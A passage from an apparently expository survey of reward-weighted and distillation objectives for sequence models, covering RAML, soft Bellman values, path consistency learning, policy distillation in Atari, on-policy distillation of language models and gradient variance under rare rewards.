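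If the "probability of success" is an exponentiated reward, exp(r(y)/τ), the E-step produces the exponentiated-reward target with the current model as its base. The target changes each round because the base is the previous round's result. After k rounds of exact fitting, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(y) exp(k·r(y)/τ), as if the temperature had been divided by k. With more rounds, all the probability moves to the best outputs unless something limits the number or size of the steps. When the model can't fit the target exactly, EM is guaranteed to increase the average of exp(r/τ), but not the average reward.

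Several methods in robotics and control follow this pattern. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalizes Dayan and Hinton's framework to robot control, turning learning into a regression that gives better actions larger weights. Relative entropy policy search (2010) limits the KL divergence between successive distributions and computes the temperature from that limit, just as posterior regularization computes its multiplier from a bound. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (2018) reweights the current policy's actions by their exponentiated values, then fits a neural network to the result.

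### The token-level form of RAML

Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, looked for a token-level target that would agree with RAML's. They required its token probabilities to multiply to RAML's target for every output, and they required the action value of ending an output to equal the immediate change in reward. They proved that exactly one set of action values meets both conditions, and that it follows the soft Bellman recursion:

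Q(h, w) = r(hw) − r(h) + τ log Σ_u exp( Q(hw, u)/τ )

The last term is absent for a token that ends the output. The reward of an unfinished prefix is the reward it would earn if the output stopped there. RAML's target is therefore the optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in an environment where each action appends a token. Norouzi and colleagues showed that the two methods share an optimum for whole outputs, and this theorem extends the result to every prefix.

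The theorem doesn't make the soft values easy to compute, so Dai and colleagues had to estimate them. Their first algorithm, value augmented maximum likelihood (VAML), trains one network to estimate Q by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion. This network receives the reference translation as input, which makes its task much easier than translating. VAML then freezes this network and trains the translation model to match its probabilities at each step.

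If the estimates of Q were perfect and the samples came from the target, VAML's loss would equal RAML's. RAML would still train on one sampled token at each position, while VAML would use the probabilities of all possible tokens there. Since both losses have the same minimum, any advantage of VAML would have to come from less noisy training.

Samples from the learned target were too alike, so Dai and colleagues trained instead on references with short stretches of words replaced at random, each weighted by its exponentiated BLEU score. Even then, the token-level loss alone was no better than RAML, probably because some estimates of Q were erratic. The version they report uses the learned target only at randomly chosen steps and ordinary maximum likelihood at the others.

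The second algorithm, entropy-regularized actor-critic (ERAC), trains on the translation model's own samples. A "critic" network estimates the future reward and entropy that each possible next token would bring under the current model. The translation model, or "actor", then shifts probability towards tokens with higher estimates, and its objective includes an entropy bonus. This training minimizes the reverse KL. ERAC must start from a model already trained by maximum likelihood.

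### Results over nine runs

Dai and colleagues tested both algorithms on German–English translation, with about 153,000 training pairs, and on MSCOCO captions. The scores are average BLEU over nine runs of each method, with standard deviations. With "input feeding", the translation model passes its attention result from each step to the next.

| Training | Translation | Translation with input feeding | Captions |
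|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.01 ± 0.20 | 28.06 ± 0.15 | 29.54 ± 0.21 |
| RAML | 27.74 ± 0.15 | 28.56 ± 0.15 | 29.84 ± 0.21 |
| VAML | 28.16 ± 0.11 | 28.84 ± 0.10 | 29.93 ± 0.22 |
| Actor-critic without entropy | 28.04 ± 0.05 | 29.05 ± 0.06 | 30.90 ± 0.20 |
| ERAC | 28.30 ± 0.06 | 29.31 ± 0.04 | 31.44 ± 0.22 |

In translation without input feeding, VAML scored 1.15 points higher than maximum likelihood. RAML alone gained 0.73 points, and the token-level target added the other 0.42. The worst VAML run (28.00) beat the best RAML run (27.93), but the runs are not fully independent because the nine VAML models share three Q networks. With input feeding, the token-level target added 0.28 points. In captioning it added only 0.09, which is well within the variation between runs. Dai and colleagues suggest that Q is harder to learn when an image has several different captions.

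ERAC beat VAML on all three tests, but most of its gain came from the actor-critic method, which also gives a separate signal for each token. Adding entropy contributed 0.26 BLEU in both translation tests and 0.54 in captioning. Entropy mattered less than the measures that kept training stable. On validation data for translation, the best setting scored 29.41 BLEU. Removing the slowly updated copy of the critic, which provides the values the critic is trained on, lowered this to 27.44, below the 28.1 that maximum likelihood scored.

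One comparison tested whether the critic has to account for future entropy. Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus for the current choice alone. In translation without input feeding, this local bonus scored 28.06, practically the same as the 28.04 without any entropy, while the full method, which includes future entropy, reached 28.30. The two-token example suggests why the versions differ. At τ = 0.5, a model with only the local bonus would start with *a* 64% of the time instead of 56%, because it ignores the greater choice that remains after *b*. At τ = 2, it would slightly prefer *a*, while the correct target prefers *b*.

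### Path consistency learning

Estimating soft values one step at a time can be slow, because information about a reward at the end has to pass back through every earlier token. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by applying the recursion to several steps at once. Taking the logarithm of the target's token probability gives, for any state s, action a and next state s′,

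V(s) − V(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)

where π is the optimal policy. If one adds up these equations along a path, the intermediate soft values cancel. The difference in soft value between the two ends equals the total reward along the path minus τ times the log probability of its actions. Nachum and colleagues proved that this holds along every path, including bad ones. They also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function satisfying the one-step equation everywhere must be optimal.

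In the two-token example at τ = 0.5, V(∅) is 1.355. The output aa has a reward of 1 and a target probability of 0.492, and 1 − 0.5 log 0.492 is 1.355. The output ab has a reward of 0 and a target probability of 0.067, and 0 − 0.5 log 0.067 is also 1.355 up to rounding, because its lower probability exactly offsets its lower reward.

Path consistency learning trains a policy and a value function to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose V(∅) is already correct but the model gives each of the four outputs a probability of 0.25. The right side then exceeds the left by 0.34 for aa, and falls short by 0.66 for ab and by 0.06 for ba and bb. Each update on aa therefore raises its probability, and each update on another output lowers that output's probability.

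The equation holds on every path, so the samples can come from the current model, an earlier version of it or a person, without importance weights. Multi-step versions of ordinary Q-learning can't be justified this way, because the rewards that follow a poor action can't be used to calculate the value of the best one. Trajectory-balance losses for language models later used the same squared error for whole outputs.

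Nachum and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding sequences of symbols. It did about as well as A3C, a strong actor-critic method, on the simple tasks and clearly better on the harder ones, and it beat a version of Q-learning on every task. These results are averages over five runs with the best settings found in a search. Adding ten expert examples to the stored data helped considerably on the hardest tasks. They also found it useful to choose stored examples mostly in proportion to their exponentiated reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which uses relative entropy in its objective to keep training stable.

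### Over-optimism in random environments

Treating control as inference can go badly wrong when an action has random consequences. Levine shows that simply conditioning on every step being optimal gives, at a temperature of 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

where the average is over the next state s′. Suppose that a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.01 and to one worth −10 otherwise, while a safe action leads to a state worth 0. The formula values the gamble at 5.4, because the rare good outcome dominates the exponential, so the agent would gamble more than 99% of the time. The gamble's average value is actually −9.8.

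The calculation goes wrong because it computes what probably happened given that everything went well. If the agent gambled and did well, it must have been lucky, so the inference changes the environment's probabilities along with those of the actions. Levine corrects this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy. This replaces the last term with E[V(s′)], as in Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 recursion, and the agent would then take the gamble about once in 18,000 tries.

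This objection doesn't apply to writing a single text, because appending a token has only one possible result, so the two formulas agree. For the same reason, path consistency learning avoids a bias that arises in random environments, where the squared error of a single sampled outcome is a biased estimate of the squared average error.

The objection does apply when a model has a conversation or uses a search engine, since the replies it receives are random. RAML has a similar bias when an input has several references. The softmax Q-distribution avoids this bias by averaging before exponentiating, much as Levine's remedy does.

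### Uncertainty about the environment

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a different objection. An agent in an unfamiliar environment should sometimes try an action to learn about its effects. The soft policy does act randomly, but how randomly depends on τ and the estimated values, not on how uncertain those estimates are.

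In the simplest example, one action has a known reward of 1, and another either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal prior probability. All the rest give slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try the uncertain action once and then keep whichever action is better. Its average loss is 1.5 compared with knowing the uncertain action's reward from the start, however many actions there are. But the uncertain action has an average reward of 0, so a soft policy rarely picks it. With 100 actions, the policy would pick it about once in 270 attempts at τ = 1 and once in 5,400 at τ = 0.25. Even at the best temperature, the soft policy's loss grows in proportion to the number of actions.

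In a harder test, DeepSea, the only large reward is in one corner of a grid. An agent reaches it only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Random choices succeed once in 2ᴺ attempts on a grid with N rows, or about once in a million for N = 20. Soft Q-learning couldn't solve large grids in a reasonable time, with or without a neural network, while methods that track the uncertainty in their estimates could.

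O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a remedy called K-learning, which keeps the soft recursion and the exponentiated policy but adds a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried and changes the temperature on a schedule. On DeepSea, it scaled about as well as Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn guess about the environment. They concede that methods based on the inference framework can work extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

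This objection matters little for RAML, because the effect of each token is known, a program can score any output exactly, and the reference already shows what a high-reward output looks like. It matters more when a model has to find good outputs by itself. A long answer that earns a reward only if every step is right resembles DeepSea, and Ranzato and colleagues' policy gradient failed from a random start for this kind of reason. Starting from a good pretrained model makes success more likely, but the soft policy still gives an output no extra probability for having an uncertain reward. This limitation also applies when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which may be wrong about unusual outputs.

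## What did policy distillation show about copying a teacher's distribution?

Soft values are hard to estimate, and Dai and colleagues had to train a separate network to get a target for each token. Distillation takes the target from an already trained model, the teacher. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and can learn from several teachers at once.

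A game-playing agent may not have output probabilities to copy. Rusu and colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers. A DQN looks at the last few frames of an Atari game, estimates the discounted future reward of each action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To get a target, they exponentiated these action values:

q(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a)/τ ) / Σ_b exp( Q(s, b)/τ )

This is an exponentiated-reward target for a single decision, with a uniform base distribution and the teacher's action value as the reward. It generally differs from the optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, because a DQN learns its values with the ordinary maximum over next actions instead of the soft maximum.

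### Why the temperature had to be low

Distillation of classifiers often uses a high temperature. A classifier tends to give one class nearly all the probability, and softening its output shows the student which other classes the teacher considers similar. Action values have the opposite problem. An Atari agent acts many times a second, so a single action rarely changes the final score much. Suppose three actions have values of 2.00, 1.98 and 1.90. At the four temperatures that Rusu and colleagues tried, the target is:

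| Temperature | Best action | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.01 worked best. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that when the target is nearly uniform, small copying errors can change which action the student ranks first. But a student trained on only the teacher's best action copies any noise in the teacher's choice between two nearly equal actions. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still uses the same loss and cites the advice to keep the temperature low.

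### Three losses and four student sizes

Rusu and colleagues compared this target with two alternatives. One student learned to predict the teacher's action values by minimizing the squared error, and another learned only the teacher's best action. All three students had the same architecture as the teacher. Many Atari games are so predictable that a network could memorize a sequence of moves, so each test game started from a position that a professional human player had reached. The scores are percentages of the teacher's score.

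| Game | Squared error on values | Best action only | Exponentiated values, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 102 | 111 |

Training with squared error did worst, even though the error fell, because squared error gives little weight to the small differences that decide which action is best. Training on the teacher's full distribution beat training on only its best action in all four games, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between either method and squared error. Policy Distillation reports these results on the same four games used to choose the temperature, which slightly favours the full distribution.

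The students could be much smaller than the teacher. Over ten games, their geometric mean score stayed above the teacher's until they had less than a fifteenth of its parameters.

| Student's parameters | Share of the teacher's | Geometric mean, % | Seaquest, % | Space Invaders, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 428,000 | 25% | 108.3 | 142.7 | 78.6 |
| 113,000 | 7% | 101.7 | 163.5 | 49.4 |
| 62,000 | 4% | 83.9 | 137.4 | 20.9 |

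The average hides large differences between games, as the last two columns show. Still, a small DQN that learns from rewards does considerably worse than a large one, so finding a good policy seems to take more capacity than storing it. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a DQN needs the extra capacity because it has to represent a series of different policies before reaching its final one.

### Several games in one network

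A DQN that learns several games at once has to fit action values on very different scales, and the games interfere with each other. On three games, a jointly trained DQN reached 83.5% of the separate teachers' scores, while a student of about the same size distilled from those teachers reached 116.9%. On ten games, the joint DQN mostly did no better than chance in preliminary tests, while a distilled network four times the size of one teacher reached 89.3% of the teachers' scores.

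Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, used nearly the same target for eight games, but the student played the games during training and the teachers only supplied the target probabilities. They did this because of exposure bias, which research on imitation had quantified. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. The expected loss can grow as εT² if the student has trained only on the teacher's games, because one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, but it grows only as εT if the student has trained on its own games.

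Parisotto and colleagues also proved that training converges when the training data comes from games the student plays. The proof covers linear models with a penalty on large weights, but the experiments used nonlinear networks without the penalty.

The Actor-Mimic student was the same size as one teacher and reached about 87% of the teachers' average scores, taking the geometric mean across games. Results on individual games ranged from 28% on Seaquest to 288% on Atlantis. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest teacher may have been too poor to copy. That can't be the full explanation, because all of Rusu and colleagues' students beat a DQN teacher on that game. It is also unclear why Actor-Mimic worked at a temperature of 1, which Rusu and colleagues had tried and rejected.

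Larger students, trained on 13 games, also served as starting points for learning new games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, a DQN that started from such a student scored 216, compared with 29 from a random start. But on Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13, it scored 23 after 10 million frames, compared with 34 from a random start.

### Replacing the distribution with its best output

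*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied distillation to translation. Word-level distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the next word at each position in the reference translation. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole translations, which requires an intractable sum. They replaced the distribution with the single best translation found by beam search, which builds a translation word by word while keeping several promising versions. The student trained on this output by maximum likelihood. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation over sentences in the limit of zero temperature.

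The results below are for English–German translation. The teacher has 221 million parameters and the student has 84 million. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. The last column gives the average probability of the greedy translation.

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of the greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
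| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The single translation is a very poor approximation of the teacher's distribution, since even the greedy output has only 1.3% of the probability. Yet training on it raised the student's greedy score by 4.2 points. The student's perplexity shows that it also became a much worse model of human translations. Kim and Rush think it no longer used capacity on unlikely translations. With beam search the gain was only 1.4 points, so much of the benefit came from making a good translation easier to find. This was useful in practice because the student with greedy decoding was ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search.

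Kim and Rush don't report scores for a student trained on random samples from the teacher, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the zero temperature from the effect of training on complete machine translations.

They also combined the teacher with the reference translation by seeking the output t that maximizes sim(t, y*) · q(t), where sim measures similarity to the reference y* and q is the teacher's probability. This product is an exponentiated-reward target with the teacher as the base, log similarity as the reward and a temperature of 1. It resembles RAML, but its base gives more weight to plausible translations instead of weighting all strings equally. In practice, they took the candidate with the highest BLEU from a beam of 35. Further training on these candidates raised the student's beam-search score from 19.0 to 19.3, and the teacher's greedy score from 17.7 to 19.6.

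### A distilled policy as the base distribution

The methods so far use distillation as a final step. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, fed the distilled policy back into reward training. They trained a separate policy πᵢ for each task, along with a shared policy π₀ that learned by maximum likelihood to imitate all of them. Each task policy maximized its own expected reward, minus c_KL times its KL divergence from π₀, plus c_Ent times its entropy. For a fixed π₀, the best task policy is

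πᵢ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)^α exp( Qᵢ(s, a)/τ ),  with τ = c_KL + c_Ent and α = c_KL/τ

where Qᵢ is the soft action value, including the penalty. The shared policy is thus a learned base distribution, which passes behaviour from one task to the others.

The entropy term keeps the task policy from becoming ever more deterministic as π₀ is updated. Suppose a single task has one decision, where action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and τ is 1. π₀ starts uniform and copies the task policy after each round. Without the entropy term, α is 1 and each round multiplies the odds of A by e, so after ten rounds they are about 22,000 to 1. The KL penalty doesn't limit this growth because π₀ moves with the task policy. With c_KL and c_Ent both at 0.5, each round takes the square root of the odds before multiplying by e, so the odds settle at e², or about 7.4 to 1.

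Teh and colleagues tested Distral in three sets of 3D environments. On eight mazes and four navigation tasks, it learned faster, reached higher scores and worked across a wider range of hyperparameter settings than the actor-critic method A3C. In the mazes, versions without the entropy term learned faster at first but finished lower. On eight laser-tag levels, which differed more from each other, Distral wasn't significantly better than training a separate A3C agent for each level. A shared policy seems to help only when the tasks have enough behaviour in common.

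### When an update has no objective

By 2019 researchers were using many versions of policy distillation. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues compared them in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) and found that some common updates don't minimize any objective function.

Let ℓ(s) be the mismatch between teacher and student in state s. If the student generates the trajectories, a natural objective is the average total mismatch along them, E_p[Σ ℓ(s)]. Changing the student's parameters affects this in two ways: it changes the mismatch in each state, and it changes which states the student visits. The true gradient has a term for each:

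E_p[ Σ ∇ℓ(s) ] + E_p[ ∇log p(trajectory) · Σ ℓ(s) ]

The usual update, as in Actor-Mimic, keeps only the first term. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this update is generally not the gradient of any function. For a gradient, the derivative of component i with respect to parameter j must equal the derivative of component j with respect to parameter i, and this update does not generally meet that condition.

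Despite the missing term, the update converges to the teacher if the student has separate parameters for each state and can reach every state. But it may never converge once a reward is added. In the paper's counterexample, the student chooses left or right twice, and the second choice uses the same parameter whichever way the student went first. Let p be the probability of going right first and s the probability of going left second. The reward favours going left second, while the teacher, which gives a signal only on the right side, favours going right again. The combined update raises p whenever s is above one half, and raises s whenever p is below one half. Unless both probabilities start at exactly one half, they cycle in a closed loop forever.

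Treating the mismatch in each later state as a negative reward restores the missing term. The student then also learns to avoid states where its distribution differs from the teacher's, and the update has an objective that can safely be combined with other rewards.

Whether the student copies the teacher also depends on the order of the two distributions in the cross-entropy. With teacher π and student p, minimizing −Σ_a π(a) log p(a) makes the student match the teacher's distribution. Minimizing the swapped version, −Σ_a p(a) log π(a), puts all the student's probability on the teacher's most probable action. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the swapped cross-entropy is 0.51 for a student that always chooses the first action and 0.67 for one that copies the teacher. Reverse KL subtracts the student's entropy from the swapped cross-entropy, which makes copying optimal again.

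In 1,000 random grid worlds, students that generated their own trajectories matched the teacher's reward in about a third of the steps needed by students that learned from the teacher's trajectories. This advantage disappeared as the teacher's behaviour became more random, because a more random teacher visits more of the grid. When Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted the teacher's best action in 25% of states, students that only copied the teacher ended at 2 to 4 points, compared with about 7 for the uncorrupted teacher. Adding the true reward raised this to about 6.5, and copying only where the teacher's expected future reward was higher than the student's raised it to about 7. These students stored separate parameters for each observation, and the researchers left large neural networks to future work.

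### On-policy distillation of language models

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) popularized a version of student-driven distillation for language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability of each token given the student's text so far. Each token's log-probability gradient then gets the weight

log q(token | prefix) − log p(token | prefix)

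where q is the teacher and p the student. Averaged over the student's choices, this update reduces the reverse KL at each position. It ignores the effect of a token on later ones, so it has the incomplete form that Czarnecki and colleagues analysed. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that including future tokens would be more correct, but found no improvement from doing so.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, give a reason to accept the token-level gradient's bias. Under their assumptions, its worst-case variance grows with the square of the answer's length, while that of the full gradient grows with the fourth power.

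Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics exam with 30 problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. By their estimate, reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the cost of writing the answers. That estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 answers to 2 million. They also cite a direct comparison by the developers of the Qwen3 models:

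| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

The tenfold saving doesn't include training the teacher, so it applies to developers who already have a stronger model. Many do, and Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as models whose developers report using this method or close variants. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding the method to the Miles training system. In an initial test, a Qwen3.5 model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without a task reward, and its performance didn't drop.

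### Failures reported in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. Fu and colleagues found that useless answers can also score well. When a student falls into a loop and repeats itself, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the repeated tokens get good scores. In a milder example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the words that start the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. A low divergence at each token of the student's text is therefore weaker evidence than a high teacher probability for the whole answer.

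Fu and colleagues also found that most sampled tokens get a negative weight, so a few positive ones dominate training. If the teacher and student split text into tokens differently, the teacher can also give a low probability to a correct token. To fix the objective, Fu and colleagues compare the two models on the teacher's most probable next tokens, instead of only the token the student sampled.

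| Method | Average over five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 36.4 |
| Standard, ignoring problematic special tokens | 40.7 |
| Comparison on the teacher's top tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Ignoring the special tokens accounts for most of the improvement over the standard method. The evidence for either fix is weak. The top-token method raises the average score on five tests by 5.3 points, but 4.7 of those points come from solving seven more problems across two 30-problem exams. The average gain on the other three tests is 1 point. Even the best version closes only about half the gap to the teacher.

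*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that training can stall while the student still differs substantially from the teacher, across several models and tasks. Starting with a student closer to the teacher may help, since Huang and colleagues proved that student samples give less noisy gradients than teacher samples when the two models are close, but can give much noisier ones when they are far apart. The *Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes runs in which reverse KL had better average accuracy than forward KL but produced much longer answers with little variety.

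A student may also learn a teacher's method without its facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student had to recall numbers from memorized tables and combine them. After training with reverse KL, it followed the steps perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL from the same teacher transferred the numbers. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a correct digit to which the student gives very low probability has almost no effect on the gradient. This result supports Thinking Machines Lab's order of training first on teacher-written text, to introduce new material, and then on the student's own text.

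## When does a fixed target make gradients less noisy?

A student that almost never writes the correct digit learns little about it from its own samples. Policy gradients have the same weakness whenever rewards are rare. Norouzi and colleagues gave this as one reason to sample from a fixed target instead. They also noted that policy gradients are extremely noisy and that the model's distribution keeps shifting during training. Cao and Xu concluded that RAML "has much lower variance than RL". Whether that holds depends on how far the model is from the target and on what is being compared.

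### Three ways to estimate a gradient

Each training step estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs. The estimate is biased if its average over many batches differs from the true gradient, and its variance measures how much it changes from batch to batch. All three estimators below add up terms of the form ∇log p(y), but they sample y from different distributions and weight the terms differently.

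| Source of samples | Weight on each sample | Bias | Main source of noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Reward, usually minus a baseline | None for expected reward | Few samples earn a high reward | The model must write new outputs at every step |
| A fixed target | 1 | None for forward KL, which is a different objective | Variety among the target's samples | Low for edit-based rewards, prohibitive for most others |
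| A convenient proposal | Target probability divided by proposal probability, normalized over the batch | Some, shrinking as the batch grows | A few samples carry most of the weight | Scoring every candidate |

The variance terms in RAML's formula for the gap between the two divergences describe the objectives, not the sampled gradients, so they don't show whether a fixed target makes gradients less noisy.

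### When one output in 1,000 earns a reward

Suppose one output earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model gives the rewarded output a probability of 0.001. A batch of 100 samples contains no rewarded output with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, and the policy gradient estimate is then zero. With 3,000 samples, the probability is still 5%. For a softmax model, the single-sample estimate of the gradient with respect to that output's score has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.032. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean requires averaging about 100,000 samples.

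A fixed target that always picks this output gives a gradient of 0.999 on every sample, with no noise. The gradient is also about 1,000 times larger, because maximum likelihood raises the logarithm of the probability, and taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the probability. Huang and colleagues prove a general version for rewards of 0 or 1, where the forward KL equals minus the log of the model's success rate if the target is the model's own distribution restricted to successful outputs. Rare rewards therefore make the gradient both noisy and tiny, and removing the noise doesn't make it larger.

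Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated how slow this can be. They took next-word probabilities from a trained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were initially most probable earned 1, and all other words earned 0. After 100,000 policy gradient steps, the correct word had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In about half the cases where the model's most probable word was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower. The simulation assumes that only one word is correct, which is too strict for translation, but it used a far higher learning rate than usual.

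### How a few weights can dominate a batch

A standard measure of what importance weights cost is the effective sample size,

n_eff = ( Σ w )² / Σ w²

which equals the number of samples if all weights are equal, and 1 if one sample has all the weight. If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 3.9. The two damaged translations in the earlier example of Pal's BLEU reward had weights of 8.3 and 61, so together they count as about 1.3 samples.

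The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is badly wrong. If the earlier output with a probability of 0.001 has an exponentiated reward 1,000 times that of the others, its target probability is 0.50. In nine out of ten batches of 100 samples from the model, the output never appears, so all weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum. In most of the other batches, it appears once, takes 91% of the weight and reduces the effective sample size to 1.2. Averaged over all batches, the estimate of its target probability is 0.09 instead of 0.50. With 10,000 samples per batch, the average is about 0.49, because the bias disappears only when batches regularly include the output.

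### Better starting points and more samples

The simplest remedy was to start from a model that already produced decent outputs, as MIXER did. Ranzato and colleagues note that a trained language model effectively chooses among roughly 50 words at each position, compared with about 10,000 for a random one. MIXER first applied the reward to only the last three words of a sentence, where there are roughly 125,000 plausible endings instead of 10¹², and then gradually extended it to earlier words. Mixing likelihood and reward without this schedule wasn't enough to get training started. MIXER drew one sample per sentence, and its baseline was a linear prediction of the reward from the network's internal state. It raised BLEU on image captioning from 27.8 to 29.2.

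Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, also started from a trained model but drew 100 translations per sentence. They removed duplicates, added the reference translation, and renormalized the model's probabilities over the resulting set S:

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ_{y′ in S} p(y′)^α

Training maximizes the average reward under Q, which has the gradient

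α Σ_{y in S} Q(y) ( r(y) − E_Q[r] ) ∇log p(y)

The set's average reward acts like a baseline, as *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also points out. But the method is biased. Choshen and colleagues proved that it doesn't maximize expected reward and can converge to a point that isn't a local maximum.

The bias was probably less harmful in practice than this suggests. Shen and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.005, which makes Q nearly uniform. A translation a billion times as probable as another gets only 1.1 times its weight. If the weights were exactly uniform and the sample were left unchanged, the expected update would be proportional to the true policy gradient, so most of the remaining bias comes from removing duplicates and adding the reference. Adding the reference guarantees that every update includes at least one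 sample with a high reward, as a fixed target does.

On five Chinese–English test sets, minimum risk training gained between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU over maximum likelihood. The gains were smaller for English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the Chinese–English data had four references per sentence and the others only one. BLEU rose with the number of samples up to 100, but increasing it to 200 added little. Minimum risk training took about 30 more hours on 20 GPUs, after 20 hours of maximum likelihood training.

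### A learned critic

A critic reduces noise differently, by predicting the reward that each possible next token would lead to. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, used the update

Σ_t Σ_a ∇p(a | prefix) Q̂(a | prefix)

where the inner sum covers every token in the vocabulary and Q̂ is the critic's estimate. The policy gradient has only one sampled token at each position and one observed score for everything that follows. The critic replaces both with averages, so the variance is lower, but any error in Q̂ biases the gradient. Like VAML's value network, their critic saw the reference output, which is possible because only training uses it.

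Several measures kept the bias under control. The critic tended to overestimate words that the model rarely wrote, so a penalty pulled its estimates towards their mean. The critic was also trained against a slowly updated copy of itself, and training didn't work at all without this copy. Both networks needed pretraining, because a random model gets almost no reward and the critic can learn almost nothing from its outputs. Dai and colleagues later pretrained their critic too, and kept some maximum likelihood training throughout to prevent divergence.

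Bahdanau and colleagues also tried using the critic only as a baseline for the policy gradient, which avoids this bias. The scores are BLEU scores from greedy decoding.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Policy gradient, simple baseline | Policy gradient, critic as baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, convolutional encoder | 19.33 | 20.92 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, recurrent encoder | 25.82 | Not reported | 27.42 | 27.27 |
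| English–French, with a likelihood term | 29.33 | Not reported | 29.83 | 30.85 |

On the small German–English dataset, the noisier estimator did slightly better. Actor-critic training fitted the training data much faster but also overfitted. Bahdanau and colleagues think that the variety of sampled outputs acts as regularization. On the English–French data, with 12 million sentence pairs, actor-critic training scored a full point higher. Lower variance thus made optimization easier, but it improved test scores only on the larger dataset.

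### A memory of rewarded outputs

In *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) trained a model to answer questions about tables by writing short programs. The training data included the answers but no reference programs, and a program earned a reward only if it returned the correct answer.

Their method stores every rewarded program in a memory B and splits the expected reward into two parts:

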